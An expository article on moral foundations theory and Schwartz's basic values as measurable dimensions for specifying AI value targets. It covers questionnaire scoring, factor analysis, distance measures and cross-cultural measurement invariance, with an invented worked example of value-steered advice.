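# Moral foundations and basic values as coordinates for AI value targets

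## Describing a moral outlook by a few scores

A value profile is a set of scores on a handful of dimensions that describes what a person, a group or an AI model treats as important. Psychologists have long drawn up such profiles from questionnaires. Most of the relevant dimensions come from moral foundations theory (MFT), which concerns judgments of right and wrong, and Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which covers people's goals in life more broadly. In recent years, some AI researchers have proposed writing down a profile in advance and then adjusting a language model until its answers express that profile. A profile used this way is called a value target.

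### The moral foundations and their questionnaires

MFT began as an attempt to explain why people disagree fiercely about morality, even within one society, while similar moral themes turn up nearly everywhere. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004 that cultures build their moralities on a small set of intuitions (quick, automatic evaluations) that are available to everyone. The first list had five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Care and fairness are called "individualizing" foundations because they protect individuals from harm and unfair treatment, and the other three are called "binding" because they hold groups together.

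*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) describes an older finding from India that Brahmins think it wrong for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death, while Westerners see nothing wrong in either. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, the societies that most psychology has studied.) MFT accounts for the difference by tracing the Brahmin judgment to purity, a concern that Westerners can also feel but attach to other things. The theory has also been used to compare political groups within a country. In the United States, liberals tend to score slightly higher than conservatives on care and fairness, and conservatives tend to score higher on the other three.

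The first Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-1, 2011) has 30 items. Half ask how relevant certain considerations are to the respondent's moral thinking, such as whether some people were treated differently from others. The other half ask how much the respondent agrees with moral statements. Atari and colleagues replaced it in 2023 with the MFQ-2. They dropped the relevance items, which had made the scores less consistent and had confused some researchers. They also split fairness into equality and proportionality, as part of a continuing dispute over how many foundations there are. They cut 116 candidate statements to 36 over four rounds of surveys, the last in 19 nations.

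| Foundation | What it concerns | Sample item from the MFQ-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Avoiding emotional and physical damage to others | "Caring for people who have suffered is an important virtue." |
| Equality | Equal treatment and equal outcomes | "Our society would have fewer problems if people had the same income." |
| Proportionality | Reward in line with merit or contribution | "I think people who are more hardworking should end up with more money." |
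| Loyalty | Cooperating with one's own group, competing with others | "It upsets me when people have no loyalty to their country." |
| Authority | Deference to legitimate authorities and defence of tradition, as sources of order | "I think obedience to parents is an important virtue." |
| Purity | Avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination | "I believe chastity is an important virtue." |

Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well). Each foundation has six statements, and its score is the average of the six ratings. For example, a hypothetical respondent, Marta, rates the authority statements. She gives 5 to cherishing traditional values, obedience to parents, learning from one's elders, and teaching children respect for authority. She gives 4 to the idea that traditions keep society orderly and 3 to the benefits of a strong leader.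 Her ratings add up to 27, so her authority score is 27/6, or 4.5.

Psychologists treat that 4.5 as an estimate of a latent score, the unobserved strength of the concern behind the answers. This makes sense only if the six answers tend to rise and fall together. Atari and colleagues checked this with omega, a coefficient that is close to 1 when items are strongly correlated. Its average across their 19 nations ranged from 0.82 for purity to 0.90 for care, which is respectable. Averaging the answers still loses information, since a second respondent who gives the strong leader a 5 and obedience to parents a 3, and otherwise answers as Marta does, also scores 4.5. That difference may matter for a question about parents, although the two respondents are interchangeable for many purposes.

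### The Schwartz values and their circle

*A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) summarizes Schwartz's theory, which derives values from three requirements of human survival: the biological needs of the organism, the need to coordinate with other people, and the need of groups to survive. Since every society faces these requirements, he expects people everywhere to recognize the resulting values, even if they weigh them differently.

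The ten basic values form a circle. In order, the first five are self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (novelty and challenge), hedonism (pleasure), achievement (personal success by social standards) and power (control over people and resources). The next three are security (the safety and stability of oneself and society), conformity (restraint of impulses that would upset others or break social norms) and tradition (respect for the customs of one's culture or religion). The last two are benevolence (concern for the welfare of people one is close to) and universalism (the same concern for all people and for nature), which brings the circle back to self-direction.

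Neighbouring values on the circle are compatible and opposite ones conflict, for practical reasons. For example, Schwartz writes in *Basic Human Values* that achievement conflicts with benevolence because a person busy seeking success is likely to neglect others who need help. Tradition and conformity sit side by side because both involve submitting to outside expectations, which come from parents, teachers and bosses for conformity and from customs and religious ideas for tradition. Two axes summarize the pattern. One sets self-enhancement (power, achievement) against self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence), and the other sets openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) against conservation (security, conformity, tradition).

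The circle also predicts that if an attitude goes most strongly with one value and least with another, its links with the other eight should decline step by step from the first to the second in both directions round the circle. Schwartz illustrates this with answers from more than 35,000 respondents to the 2002–3 European Social Survey on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. People high on conformity and tradition tended to disagree, and people high on hedonism and universalism tended to agree. MFT has no comparable geometry. However, the number ten is partly a convenience, because Schwartz treats the circle as a continuum that researchers can divide into as many or as few values as they find useful. A later version of the theory has 19.

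His questionnaires mostly avoid abstract words. According to GESIS, a German social-science institute, the European Social Survey's Human Values Scale consists of 21 short portraits. One of the two benevolence portraits describes someone who finds it very important to help the people around them and wants to care for their well-being. Respondents rate on a six-point scale how much the person is like them, and each value's score is the average rating of its two or three portraits. The 2012 round had 54,673 respondents in 29 countries. *Revision and Cross-Cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-Completion Modes* (2025) presents a newer version with 20 shorter items.

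Some people give high ratings to nearly everything, so GESIS recommends centring value scores for most comparisons, which means subtracting each person's average over all items from each of their value scores. Suppose one respondent rates benevolence 6 but averages 5.5 overall, and another rates it 5 with an average of 3.8. Their centred scores are 0.5 and 1.2, so the second respondent gives benevolence higher priority despite rating it lower. Schwartz's reason for centring, quoted by Borg and Bardi, is that trade-offs between values are what influence behaviour and attitudes. Centred scores average roughly zero, so nobody can score high on all ten values. The MFQ-2's published scoring doesn't include centring, and a respondent may score 5 on every foundation. Anyone writing a value target therefore has to know which kind of score it uses, because a target of "high on everything" is contradictory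 if the scores are centred.

### From a profile to a target

Developers usually shape a language model's conduct using preferences learned from ratings. In the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two answers. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Values enter through the raters' choices, and nobody has to write them down. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object that such methods assume a model should fit the "average" human preference and so treat differences between people as noise. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of AI in organizational decisions, similarly suggests that training on pooled preferences may build in a consensus value system.

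With a value target, the developers state the values first. Yao, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Value FULCRA*, treat the ten Schwartz values as the axes of a ten-dimensional space. A model's reply has a position in that space, according to which values it supports or opposes, and so does the target. Alignment, the business of getting a system to act on the intended values, then means shrinking the distance between the two. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, use the Schwartz values and the moral foundations, along with lists of duties and rights, as "canonical coordinate systems", and they add a strength to each value. In their definition, a user's question $x$ comes with a set of pairs $(a_i, \lambda_i)$, where $a_i$ is a value and $\lambda_i$ the intensity at which the reply should express it. A model is steerable if its reply $y$ satisfies

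$$I(y \mid x, a_i) \approx \lambda_i \quad \text{for every } i,$$

where $I$ measures how strongly the reply expresses the value. Much hangs on $I$. Some person or program has to judge how much "authority" a paragraph of advice contains, so human or machine judgments do not go away. They move from the question "which answer is better?" to the question "how much of this value does the answer express?". Nor do the two approaches exclude each other; Kim and colleagues want models to follow values in addition to preferences.

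Value targets are one way to make a single system serve people who disagree. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three such ways. Suppose a user asks whether grown children should take in an elderly parent.

- **Overton pluralism:** the model shows the range of reasonable answers, here perhaps care at home, a care home and various arrangements in between. (The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that a public finds acceptable at a given time.)
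- **Steerable pluralism:** the model answers faithfully from whichever outlook someone has specified.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer about as often as a chosen population would, so that if 60% of the population favour care at home, about 60% of the model's answers do too.

Giving a model a value target is a form of steerable pluralism. So is personalization, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), since it steers the model to one user's values. *Whose Alignment?* takes steering a model "faithfully" to require that the model actually adopt the specified outlook, and warns that models can produce similarly accurate outputs through quite different procedures.

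### An invented profile at work

Suppose Marta has filled in the whole MFQ-2, with these results:

| Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.8 |

She writes to an assistant that has this profile as its target. Her father is 84 and can no longer live alone safely. Her brother favours a care home. If she takes her father in, she will have to halve her working hours. She asks the assistant what she should do.

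The assistant would probably begin with what Marta owes her father, and would give his wishes a good deal of authority. It might treat the care home as a fallback for when his needs exceed what the family can manage. Because Marta scores low on equality and fairly high on proportionality, it would not insist that she and her brother do equal shares of the work. It might suggest that whoever does more should receive more in return, from her brother's income or from the estate. Because of her care score, it would pay attention to her father's distress at leaving his house and to her own exhaustion.

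Lowering authority to 2.0 and raising equality to 4.5, with the other scores unchanged, changes the advice, though the reply should still include the same facts about costs, medical needs and local services. The assistant would ask why the daughter should give up half her job while the son keeps all of his, propose an even split of hours or money, and present a good care home as a respectable first choice.

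Both replies seem like sensible interpretations of Marta's six average scores, but to get from those scores to advice, the assistant has to assume a good deal that she never told it. None of the 36 statements in the MFQ-2 is about who should look after a parent. The loyalty items mention country, community and a sports team, but not family. The closest item is about the value of obedience to parents, and a person can firmly believe that children should be obedient while thinking that frail old people are better off with professionals. The care score doesn't show whose suffering should count for more when keeping her father comfortable harms Marta's health.

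### The proposal in six premises

Even so, a target made of a few scores is appealing because people can read and adjust it. Marta can look at her one-line target, decide that 4.5 for authority is too high, and ask for 3.5. She couldn't do this with a reward model, the predictor of raters' choices in RLHF, because its values are spread over many unlabeled numerical weights. An outside critic could also compare two companies' targets without access to their training data. Yao and colleagues list three advantages over both the usual standard of being helpful, honest and harmless and lists of specific risks: clarity about the goal, adaptability to new situations and changing norms, and transparency in how values lead to decisions. Kim and colleagues add stability, arguing that preferences often reflect the surface of a choice or its context, whereas values are enduring priorities that explain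 people's choices.

These advantages are worth having only if the numbers can do the work that the proposal gives them. That depends on six premises:

1. A few dimensions capture how moral outlooks vary. Marta's six scores must leave out nothing large.
2. Scores are comparable across people and countries. A 4.5 for authority must mean the same in Lagos as in Lima.
3. People and models can share one scale. The 4.5 that Marta earned by ticking boxes must correspond to some measurable quality of an assistant's replies.
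4. Developers can move a model to a chosen point. Raising authority to 4.5 must not drag purity or loyalty up with it.
5. The point fixes the judgments that people want from it. Given her scores, the assistant must reach roughly the advice Marta would endorse on reflection.
6. It is right to aim there.

The first five premises are factual claims, so evidence can count for or against each. Published proposals rely on several of them at once. Yao and colleagues say that people in all cultures recognize the ten Schwartz values, and that any language model's behaviour can be located in the space these values span. The fourth premise was still unsettled in 2026, when Kim and colleagues described the reliability of steering to a stated intensity as "not yet well characterized" and made it one of the questions for their experiments.

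The sixth premise is a moral claim, and it would not follow even if the other five were true. A developer might hit a target exactly and still be wrong to have chosen it, because the outlook is cruel or because the person who set it had no right to decide for everyone who uses the system. Sorensen and colleagues, who favour steerable systems, accept that somebody must decide which outlooks a model may take on, and that this choice can be arbitrary.

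## How many moral dimensions there are and what makes one

Marta's profile has six scores because the MFQ-2 measures six foundations. The MFQ-1 would have given her five, and a Schwartz questionnaire ten. Some psychologists believe that a single concern lies behind all moral judgment, and others list seven. The first premise, that a few dimensions capture how moral outlooks vary, is hard to test until it is clear what is being counted.

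### How factor analysis works

Several of the counts rest on factor analysis, a method for summarizing many answers by a few underlying scores. A researcher puts the same items to many people and calculates the correlation between every pair of items. (A correlation of 1 means that two answers rise and fall together perfectly, 0 that they are unrelated, and -1 that one falls exactly as the other rises.) The 36 items of the MFQ-2 make 630 pairs. Where a group of items rise and fall together, the researcher supposes that an unobserved variable, a factor, lies behind them, and estimates how strongly each item depends on it. This strength is the item's loading. With one factor and standardized answers, the model is

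$$x_j = \lambda_j f + e_j,$$

where $x_j$ is a person's answer to item $j$, $f$ is their latent score, $\lambda_j$ is the loading and $e_j$ is whatever else affects the answer. If these leftovers are unrelated to each other, two items should correlate at the product of their loadings.

For example, in the 19-nation data of Atari and colleagues, the item on chastity loads 0.84 on the purity factor, and an item on admiring people who stay virgins until marriage loads 0.79. Purity alone should make the two items correlate at about 0.84 × 0.79, or 0.66. Another purity item, about preferring natural medicines, loads only 0.25, so purity should make it correlate with the chastity item at about 0.21.

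To choose the number of factors, the researcher compares the correlations the model implies with those in the data, and keeps adding factors while each one improves the match enough to justify the added complexity. A common measure of the match is the comparative fit index (CFI), where 1 is a perfect fit and 0.95 or more is good by convention. Finally, the researcher names the factors by reading the items that load on them.

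The dimensions a study finds depend on the researcher's choices as well as on the respondents. A questionnaire without items on honesty cannot produce an honesty factor. In their last round, Atari and colleagues dropped 14 of their 50 remaining items because they loaded on more than one factor. This is normal practice, but it partly explains why the six foundations separate so neatly. Some overlap remains. For example, an item about the loyalty of a sports team's members loads 0.10 on loyalty and 0.36 on authority.

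Analysts can also choose where the axes go. Suppose two factors, care and authority, account for a set of answers. An analyst could turn the axes by 45 degrees, replacing the factors with "overall moral concern" and "leaning towards care over authority", and the new pair would reproduce the correlations equally well. Analysts usually turn the axes until each item loads on as few factors as possible, because the result is easier to read. The data are therefore better evidence for how many axes are needed than for which ones.

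### Summaries, mechanisms and settings

The word "dimension" can mean a statistical summary of how people differ, a mechanism in the mind that produces judgments, or an axis that a developer uses to specify a target. Clothes sizes show how these differ. Height, arm length and chest width tend to go together, so small, medium and large are a workable summary of how bodies vary, but no mechanism in the body corresponds to a size. The sizes are also convenient for ordering shirts, though they don't work well for someone with long arms and a narrow chest.

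Evidence for a dimension in one sense is not evidence for it in the others. Factor analysis detects only differences between people, so a mechanism that works equally strongly in everyone produces no factor. If all respondents were equally horrified by the killing of children, the survey would show no factor for that horror, however much it shaped their judgments. A factor can also appear without a matching mechanism. If one political party champions both the flag and sexual restraint, its supporters may come to endorse both, and the two will correlate even if different parts of the mind produce them. There is some evidence that politics affects the answers. *Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates, 2021) describes an experiment by Ciuk that added party and group cues to MFQ items, and people's endorsement of the items shifted with their partisan alignment.

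A developer can use any quantity that can be described and measured in a model's replies as an axis of a value target, even if it isn't a factor or mechanism in people. Only tests on models can show whether a language model can become more deferential to authority without also becoming more concerned with purity, even if the two are separate factors or mechanisms in people.

### The rival counts

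The main proposals count different kinds of thing, which is why they can look further apart than they are.

| Number | Dimensions | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perceived harm | The mechanism behind all moral judgment |
| 2 | Individualizing, binding | Groupings of the moral foundations |
| 5 | Care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity | Intuitions that every culture can build on |
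| 6 | The same, with equality and proportionality in place of fairness | The same |
| 7 | Family, group, reciprocity, bravery, respect, fairness, property | Forms of cooperation |
| 10 or 19 | The Schwartz values | Segments of a continuous circle |

The psychologist Kurt Gray and his colleagues propose the shortest list, which has one dimension, perceived harm. In *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) traced moral judgment to a mental template of an intentional agent and a suffering victim. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Schein and Gray (2018) admit that the early claims went beyond the evidence and present a fuller version. On their account, people condemn an act when it breaks a norm, arouses negative feelings and seems to harm someone vulnerable. To illustrate the role of harm, they note that people who read that a man intentionally "gished" a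 little girl and that she cried judge that he did wrong, even though the verb is made up. Gray's book *Outraged* also puts the perception of harm at the core of all moral judgments, Deseret News (2025) reported.

Supporters of MFT have cited "harmless wrongs", such as eating a dog or consensual incest, as evidence that people condemn some acts for reasons other than harm, most obviously purity. Schein and Gray reply that the researchers declared these acts harmless, while participants see substantial harm in them. They cite the American campaigner Anita Bryant. Her opposition to gay rights looks like a clear case of purity, but she believed that gay rights would turn children gay, destroy their souls, undermine the family, bankrupt the nation and eventually lead to anarchy.

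A difficulty for Schein and Gray's theory is that people may see harm in an act because they already think it wrong. Schein and Gray accept that this happens and include it in their theory as one half of a loop. But perceived harm would then accompany condemnation whether it was the cause or the result. They answer that people also perceive harm when researchers measure their intuitive responses, without giving them ample time to reason. This makes deliberate excuse-making a less likely explanation, though a fast link could still run in either direction. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology published a reply that describes the theory's simplicity as exciting but possibly too good to be true. Atari and colleagues object that single-principle theories offer no reason, apart from simplicity, why humans should have only one morality.

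However, this dispute matters less for a value target than it might seem. Schein and Gray say that perceived harm can support endlessly many values, and they do not think one score could describe a person's outlook. They treat the foundations as categories of values, much as genres are categories of music. A single harm score would be nearly useless as a target, because Bryant and her opponents both opposed harm. To use this theory, a developer would have to record whom a user sees as vulnerable (children, animals, souls, the nation), whom the user holds responsible and what the user counts as damage.

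**Five or more foundations.** MFT's founders say explicitly that they are looking for mechanisms. *Moral Foundations Theory*, a 2013 chapter by Jesse Graham, Haidt and others, proposes criteria for deciding what counts as a foundation. Atari and colleagues list five:

1. The concern is common when people judge the conduct of others in matters that do not involve themselves.
2. It produces automatic emotional evaluations.
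3. It is widespread across cultures, though not necessarily universal.
4. There is evidence that people are innately prepared for it.
5. A robust evolutionary model already explains it.

No factor analysis could establish all of this. A survey can show that people differ in how much they value equality, but showing innate preparedness requires other evidence, so Atari and colleagues cite studies of young children and nonhuman primates for both equality and proportionality. The criteria also don't fix the number of foundations. Graham and his co-authors wrote that there might be 74, or 122, or 27, or only five, but certainly more than one. Liberty, honour, honesty, ownership and efficiency are all candidates. Atari and colleagues say they left these out of their study because valid cross-cultural measures don't exist yet. The questionnaire currently covers six foundations, but the theory allows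 for more.

The original five foundations fit survey answers poorly. Five factors usually fit the MFQ-1 better than one or two, but none of the 19 earlier results that Zakharin and Bates collected reached a CFI of 0.95, and the large American sample in the original validation reached only 0.824. In five datasets totalling 11,496 people, they found that seven factors fit well. Care and fairness each remained a single factor, loyalty split into loyalty to clan and loyalty to country, purity split into purity and sanctity, and authority narrowed to respect for hierarchy. Their model also needed several broader factors, including a left–right "moral tilt" and a general factor that partly reflects a habit of agreeing with items regardless of their content. Harper and Rhodes, using British samples and some extra items on liberty, preferred three factors: traditionalism, compassion and liberty.

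The split in loyalty also matters for the MFQ-2, even though its items are new. The three items with the highest loadings on its loyalty factor (0.70 to 0.83) are all about one's country, so a high loyalty score may mainly reflect patriotism.

**Equality and proportionality.** The case for the sixth foundation is stronger. Across the 19 nations, the average correlation between equality and proportionality scores was only 0.21, which is low for two supposed measures of the same concern for fairness. The correlation was highest in the United Arab Emirates, at 0.47, and indistinguishable from zero in Belgium, at -0.04, so a Belgian's equality score doesn't help predict how much they care about merit. Equality is also associated with left-wing views and proportionality with right-wing ones. A single fairness score would average the two and could easily give a socialist and a believer in free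 markets the same number. This is good evidence for summarizing them separately, whether or not they come from two mechanisms.

Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues start from the idea that morality exists to support cooperation, and derive seven forms of cooperation: family, group, reciprocity, bravery, respect, fairness and property. Zakharin and Bates report that Curry's group thinks MFT merges concerns that should be separate, leaves out heroism, and includes care and purity, which the group doesn't regard as moral concerns in their own right. Atari and colleagues answer that dropping purity removes a concern that matters especially outside the West. Their own figures support them. On a five-point scale, purity averaged 3.94 among Muslims, 3.21 among Christians and 2.45 among people with no religion, a bigger gap than on any other foundation. Yet Curry's list has an advantage for someone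 like Marta, because it gives family its own dimension.

### How the foundations group together

The count of two comes from dividing the foundations into individualizing and binding ones, a division so common in American research that it can look like a fact about morality in general. Atari and colleagues tested it with network analysis. They treated each foundation as a node and connected two nodes if their scores were still related after controlling for all the others. An algorithm then grouped closely linked nodes into clusters.

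In the United States, the moral foundations divided clearly into two clusters. In MFQ-1 answers from 262,629 visitors to a research website, care and fairness formed one cluster and the binding foundations (loyalty, authority and purity) formed the other, with almost no connection between the two. In MFQ-2 answers from 515 Americans, care and equality formed one cluster, and proportionality joined the binding foundations in the other.

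In 16 of the other 19 countries, all six foundations belonged to one cluster. Only Ireland, New Zealand and Peru had two. (The study's text gives the number of two-cluster samples as four but names only these three, which with the other 16 make 19.) In Ireland and New Zealand, as in the United States, care and equality were separate from the rest, but in Peru the separate pair was equality and purity. Atari and colleagues conclude that the complete separation is a WEIRD phenomenon. That may be a little too broad, because Belgium, France and Switzerland are rich Western countries and had one cluster each. Ireland and New Zealand, which share the American pattern, are both rich and English-speaking. The national samples were also small, at about 205 people each, so the method could have missed a weak division.

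A larger study from Ghana supports the doubts about the two groups. *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* (2025) reanalyses the MFQ-2 answers of 1,049 trainee teachers. The six-factor model fit well, with a CFI of 0.980. Adding individualizing and binding as broader factors above the six brought no improvement, and the two correlated at 0.97, which makes them practically the same variable. Trainee teachers at one university may not represent Ghana as a whole, and the combined individualizing items were not very consistent with each other, but the result is hard to reconcile with two separate moral outlooks.

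Authority had the strongest links to the other foundations in the networks of 14 of the 19 countries. Loyalty did in three (Argentina, Egypt and Saudi Arabia), equality in Belgium and proportionality in Morocco. So in most of these countries, the foundation that Marta might want to turn down from 4.5 to 3.5 is the one most strongly linked to the rest. But the links are correlations across people, and Atari and colleagues note that whether changing one foundation would change another is largely unexamined.

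### Why plain distance misleads when dimensions overlap

Correlated dimensions make it harder to measure how close a model is to its target. The moral foundations are often correlated, but the obvious measure, the straight-line distance between two profiles, treats them as unrelated. In a later study by Atari and colleagues, mostly of Americans, a separate questionnaire on group loyalty correlated at 0.78 with the MFQ-2's loyalty score, but also at 0.70 with its authority score and 0.60 with its purity score.

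Suppose, with invented numbers, that loyalty and authority correlate at 0.8 in some population. Scores are in standard deviations from the average, and the target is the average person, who scores 0 on both. Model A scores +1 on both, while Model B scores +1 on loyalty and -1 on authority. By Pythagoras, each model is $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2}$, or about 1.41, from the target.

Yet A resembles a great many people, because those who score high on loyalty usually score high on authority too. B combines strong loyalty with weak respect for authority, which is rare in this population. Mahalanobis distance takes this into account. For two standardized scores $x$ and $y$ with correlation $r$, it is

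$$D = \sqrt{\frac{x^2 - 2rxy + y^2}{1 - r^2}}.$$

| Model | Loyalty | Authority | Plain distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | 1.41 | 1.05 |
| B | +1 | -1 | 1.41 | 3.16 |

B is now three times as far from the target as A. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 57% of people are further from the average than A, and fewer than 1% are further than B. Plain distance overstates how far A is from the target because it counts what is largely one difference twice, once as loyalty and once as authority.

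The correction depends on which population the correlations come from, though. A profile one standard deviation above average on equality and one below on proportionality is 1.39 from the average if the correlation between the two is -0.04, as in Belgium, and 1.94 if it is 0.47, as in the United Arab Emirates. The comparison also assumes that the scores mean the same thing in both countries, which needs separate tests.

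Atari and colleagues used a version of this measure to compare men and women. The gaps on single foundations were small, but the combined distance averaged 1.06 across the 19 countries, which counts as large. Adjustments for small samples and unreliable scores account for part of that distance. In Mexico, they raised the figure from 0.56 to 2.13, so relying heavily on any one country's result would be unwise.

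Mahalanobis distance also doesn't determine what a developer should aim for, because it measures how unusual a combination is. A user who is fiercely loyal to her friends and distrusts all authority may be one in a hundred and still want an assistant that reflects her outlook, so B would be the better model for her.

### Opposites on the Schwartz circle

In MFT, overlap between dimensions is something to discover in the data, whereas the Schwartz circle predicts it. In an idealized circle, with the ten values evenly spaced 36 degrees apart, a person's centred score on each value would depend on its angle from the value they care about most. Someone who puts benevolence first, with a score of 1, would have these scores:

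| Steps from benevolence | Values | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Benevolence | 1.00 |
| 1 | Tradition, universalism | 0.81 |
| 2 | Conformity, self-direction | 0.31 |
| 3 | Security, stimulation | -0.31 |
| 4 | Power, hedonism | -0.81 |
| 5 | Achievement | -1.00 |

These numbers are cosines of the angles, and real people's scores fit the pattern much less closely. On a strict circle, though, choosing the leading value and its strength would also fix the other nine scores, so a developer would have only two independent numbers to set. Dividing the same circle into 19 values instead of ten would not add a third.

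Raising benevolence on this circle should lower achievement, but a developer using the ten-dimensional space of Yao and colleagues can set a target that is very high on both. If an assistant then has to advise someone whose career gets in the way of helping a friend, the target doesn't determine which should come first.

### What the list decides before anyone sets a score

A developer's choice of taxonomy determines which differences between people an assistant can represent. Marta scores 4.2 on care and 2.3 on equality. With only two axes, these would be averaged into one individualizing score of 3.25, the same as for somebody with 3.25 on each. That score would no longer show that she cares strongly about suffering but not about equal shares.

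With Curry's seven dimensions, Marta could say directly how much family counts for her, but she couldn't record her views on purity. The Schwartz values would describe her dilemma as a conflict between benevolence, which favours looking after her father, and achievement, which favours keeping her full working hours. Gray's theory would frame it as a question of whom she sees as more vulnerable, her father or herself. A developer could match the target perfectly under each scheme and still get different advice from each, even though Marta's views were the same.

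## Whether the same score means the same thing in different countries

Atari and colleagues found average authority scores of 4.21 in Nigeria and 3.81 in Peru. Marta's authority score of 4.5 would be half a standard deviation above the average in Nigeria and one standard deviation above it in Peru. Many gaps between countries are much wider. Average care scores were 4.38 in Egypt and 3.03 in Japan, and average purity scores were 4.19 in Egypt and 2.51 in Ireland.

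The second premise, that scores are comparable across people and countries, depends on whether researchers can separate the possible explanations for a difference in scores. Japanese people may have scored lower than Egyptians on care because they care less about suffering, because they are more reluctant to say that a statement describes them "extremely well", or because the Japanese translation sounds stronger than the Arabic one. Japan had the lowest average on five of the six foundations, which is what a habit of cautious answering would produce.

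### Intercepts, loadings and levels of invariance

To do so, they add one term to the factor model. For a person with latent score $f$, the answer to item $j$ is

$$x_j = \tau_j + \lambda_j f + e_j,$$

or, in words, answer = intercept + loading × latent score + error. The intercept, $\tau_j$, is the answer to expect from someone whose latent score is zero. (Standardized answers average zero, so the simpler version of the formula could leave it out.) The loading, $\lambda_j$, is the number of points by which the answer rises for each extra point of latent score. Measurement invariance means that these quantities are the same in every group.

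Suppose an authority item has a loading of 0.8 in two countries, A and B, but an intercept of 1.0 in A and 1.6 in B, perhaps because B's translation is milder and easier to agree with. Take one person from each country, both with a latent score of 3:

- In A, the answer is 1.0 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4.
- In B, the answer is 1.6 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.0.

A researcher who converts the 4.0 using A's scale will infer a latent score of (4.0 − 1.0)/0.8, or 3.75. The two people care equally about authority, so this estimate is 0.75 too high.

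Comparisons within B are still sound. A person there with a latent score of 4 answers 4.8, which is 0.8 more than a person there with a score of 3, and the difference is the same in A. Unequal loadings would make this difference vary between countries. In a country with an intercept of 2.2 and a loading of 0.4, a person with a latent score of 3 answers 3.4, as in A. But a person with a score of 4 answers 3.8 there and 4.2 in A, so an extra point of concern for authority raises the answer by only half as much.

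The error in a foundation's average score depends on how many of its six items have shifted intercepts. If one intercept is 0.6 too high, the score rises by 0.1, and if all six are, it rises by 0.6.

Researchers distinguish three rising levels of invariance, and each permits more comparisons:

| Level | What is the same in every group | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | Whether the same concerns appear, but no scores |
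| Metric | The loadings as well | Differences between people within each group, and how strongly a foundation goes with something else, such as religiosity |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Group averages, and individuals from different groups |

Some researchers add a fourth level, strict invariance, which also requires the errors to vary by the same amount in every group. Researchers disagree about how much invariance a given comparison needs.

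The tests check whether the difference between countries is consistent across items. If people in B valued authority more, their answers to all the authority items should be higher, in proportion to the loadings. If only the item about a strong leader is higher, its intercept probably differs. A researcher first fits the model with separate loadings and intercepts for each group, then forces the loadings to be equal, then the intercepts, and checks how much the fit worsens at each step. By a common rule, a fall of more than 0.01 in the CFI is a sign that invariance has failed.

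A questionnaire can pass the test for scalar invariance even if people in one country are more cautious in their ratings. If Japanese respondents rated every care statement half a point lower than equally caring Egyptians, and the loadings were all similar, the data would look the same as if the Japanese cared less.

### Tests of the MFQ-1

The most demanding test of the MFQ-1 is by Iurino and Saucier (2020), whose results Atari and colleagues cite among their reasons for revising the questionnaire. The original validation had drawn nearly 95% of its participants from Western industrialized democracies. Iurino and Saucier used a 2012 online survey of people at universities and colleges, which included the questionnaire's 20-item short form. They kept the 27 countries with at least 100 respondents, about 8,000 people in total, and randomly divided the countries into three sets of nine, each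 with countries from around the world, so they could revise the model on one set and check the revision on another.

The five-factor model failed in all nine countries in the first set. In each country, the estimated correlation between at least two factors was above 1, which is impossible and usually means that the model has more factors than the answers support. The nine countries included the United States and Germany, so cultural distance from the West can't fully explain the failures.

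Iurino and Saucier then removed differences between countries in the average and spread of answers, pooled the answers from all nine countries, and looked for the five factors closest to the original ones. Only 10 of the 20 items loaded most strongly on the factor they were written for. Question format seems to have mattered as well as content, since only one of the new factors drew substantially on both the relevance items and the agreement items.

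In the second set, this revised model ran in six of nine countries: China, Morocco, Peru, Spain, Thailand and Ukraine. Across the 1,906 respondents there, the CFI was 0.870 for configural invariance, well below the conventional 0.95. It fell to 0.819 when the loadings had to be equal, and to 0.621 when the intercepts did too. The last drop is about twenty times the usual allowance. When each country was taken separately, Morocco had the best fit of the six (0.951) and Spain the worst (0.788), so the poor fit didn't follow a simple division between the West and the rest. In the third set, the revised model ran only in Brazil and Singapore.

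Iurino and Saucier list several reasons for caution:

- The short form has only four items per foundation, two in each format, which was too few to separate the effect of the format from that of the foundation.
- Everyone saw the items in the same order. People may have answered neighbouring questions alike, which would inflate the correlations between factors.
- The national samples were modest, from 139 people in Mexico to 411 in Morocco.
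- The respondents took part for money, whereas those in the original validation had sought out the questionnaire because it interested them.

Two other questionnaires did better with data from the same survey. One was the Social Axioms Survey, which measures general beliefs about how the world works. Its model ran properly in all but two countries. An international team developed it from the outset, whereas the MFQ-1 was a Western questionnaire later used elsewhere. Iurino and Saucier recommend the international approach. These results make it less likely that the survey itself caused the MFQ-1's problems, though they don't rule out the short form as the cause.

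In *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, De Buck and Pauwels (2023) gave a Dutch translation of the short form to 1,496 students in Ghent, Belgium, and the five-factor model failed there too. The short form's five scores had reliabilities between 0.41 and 0.53, where 0.70 is the usual minimum. The students also completed a different measure of the same foundations, in which they said how much money they would want to do things such as kick a dog in the head. The five-factor model fit that measure fairly well, with a CFI of 0.940, so the trouble with the short form was at least partly in its questions.

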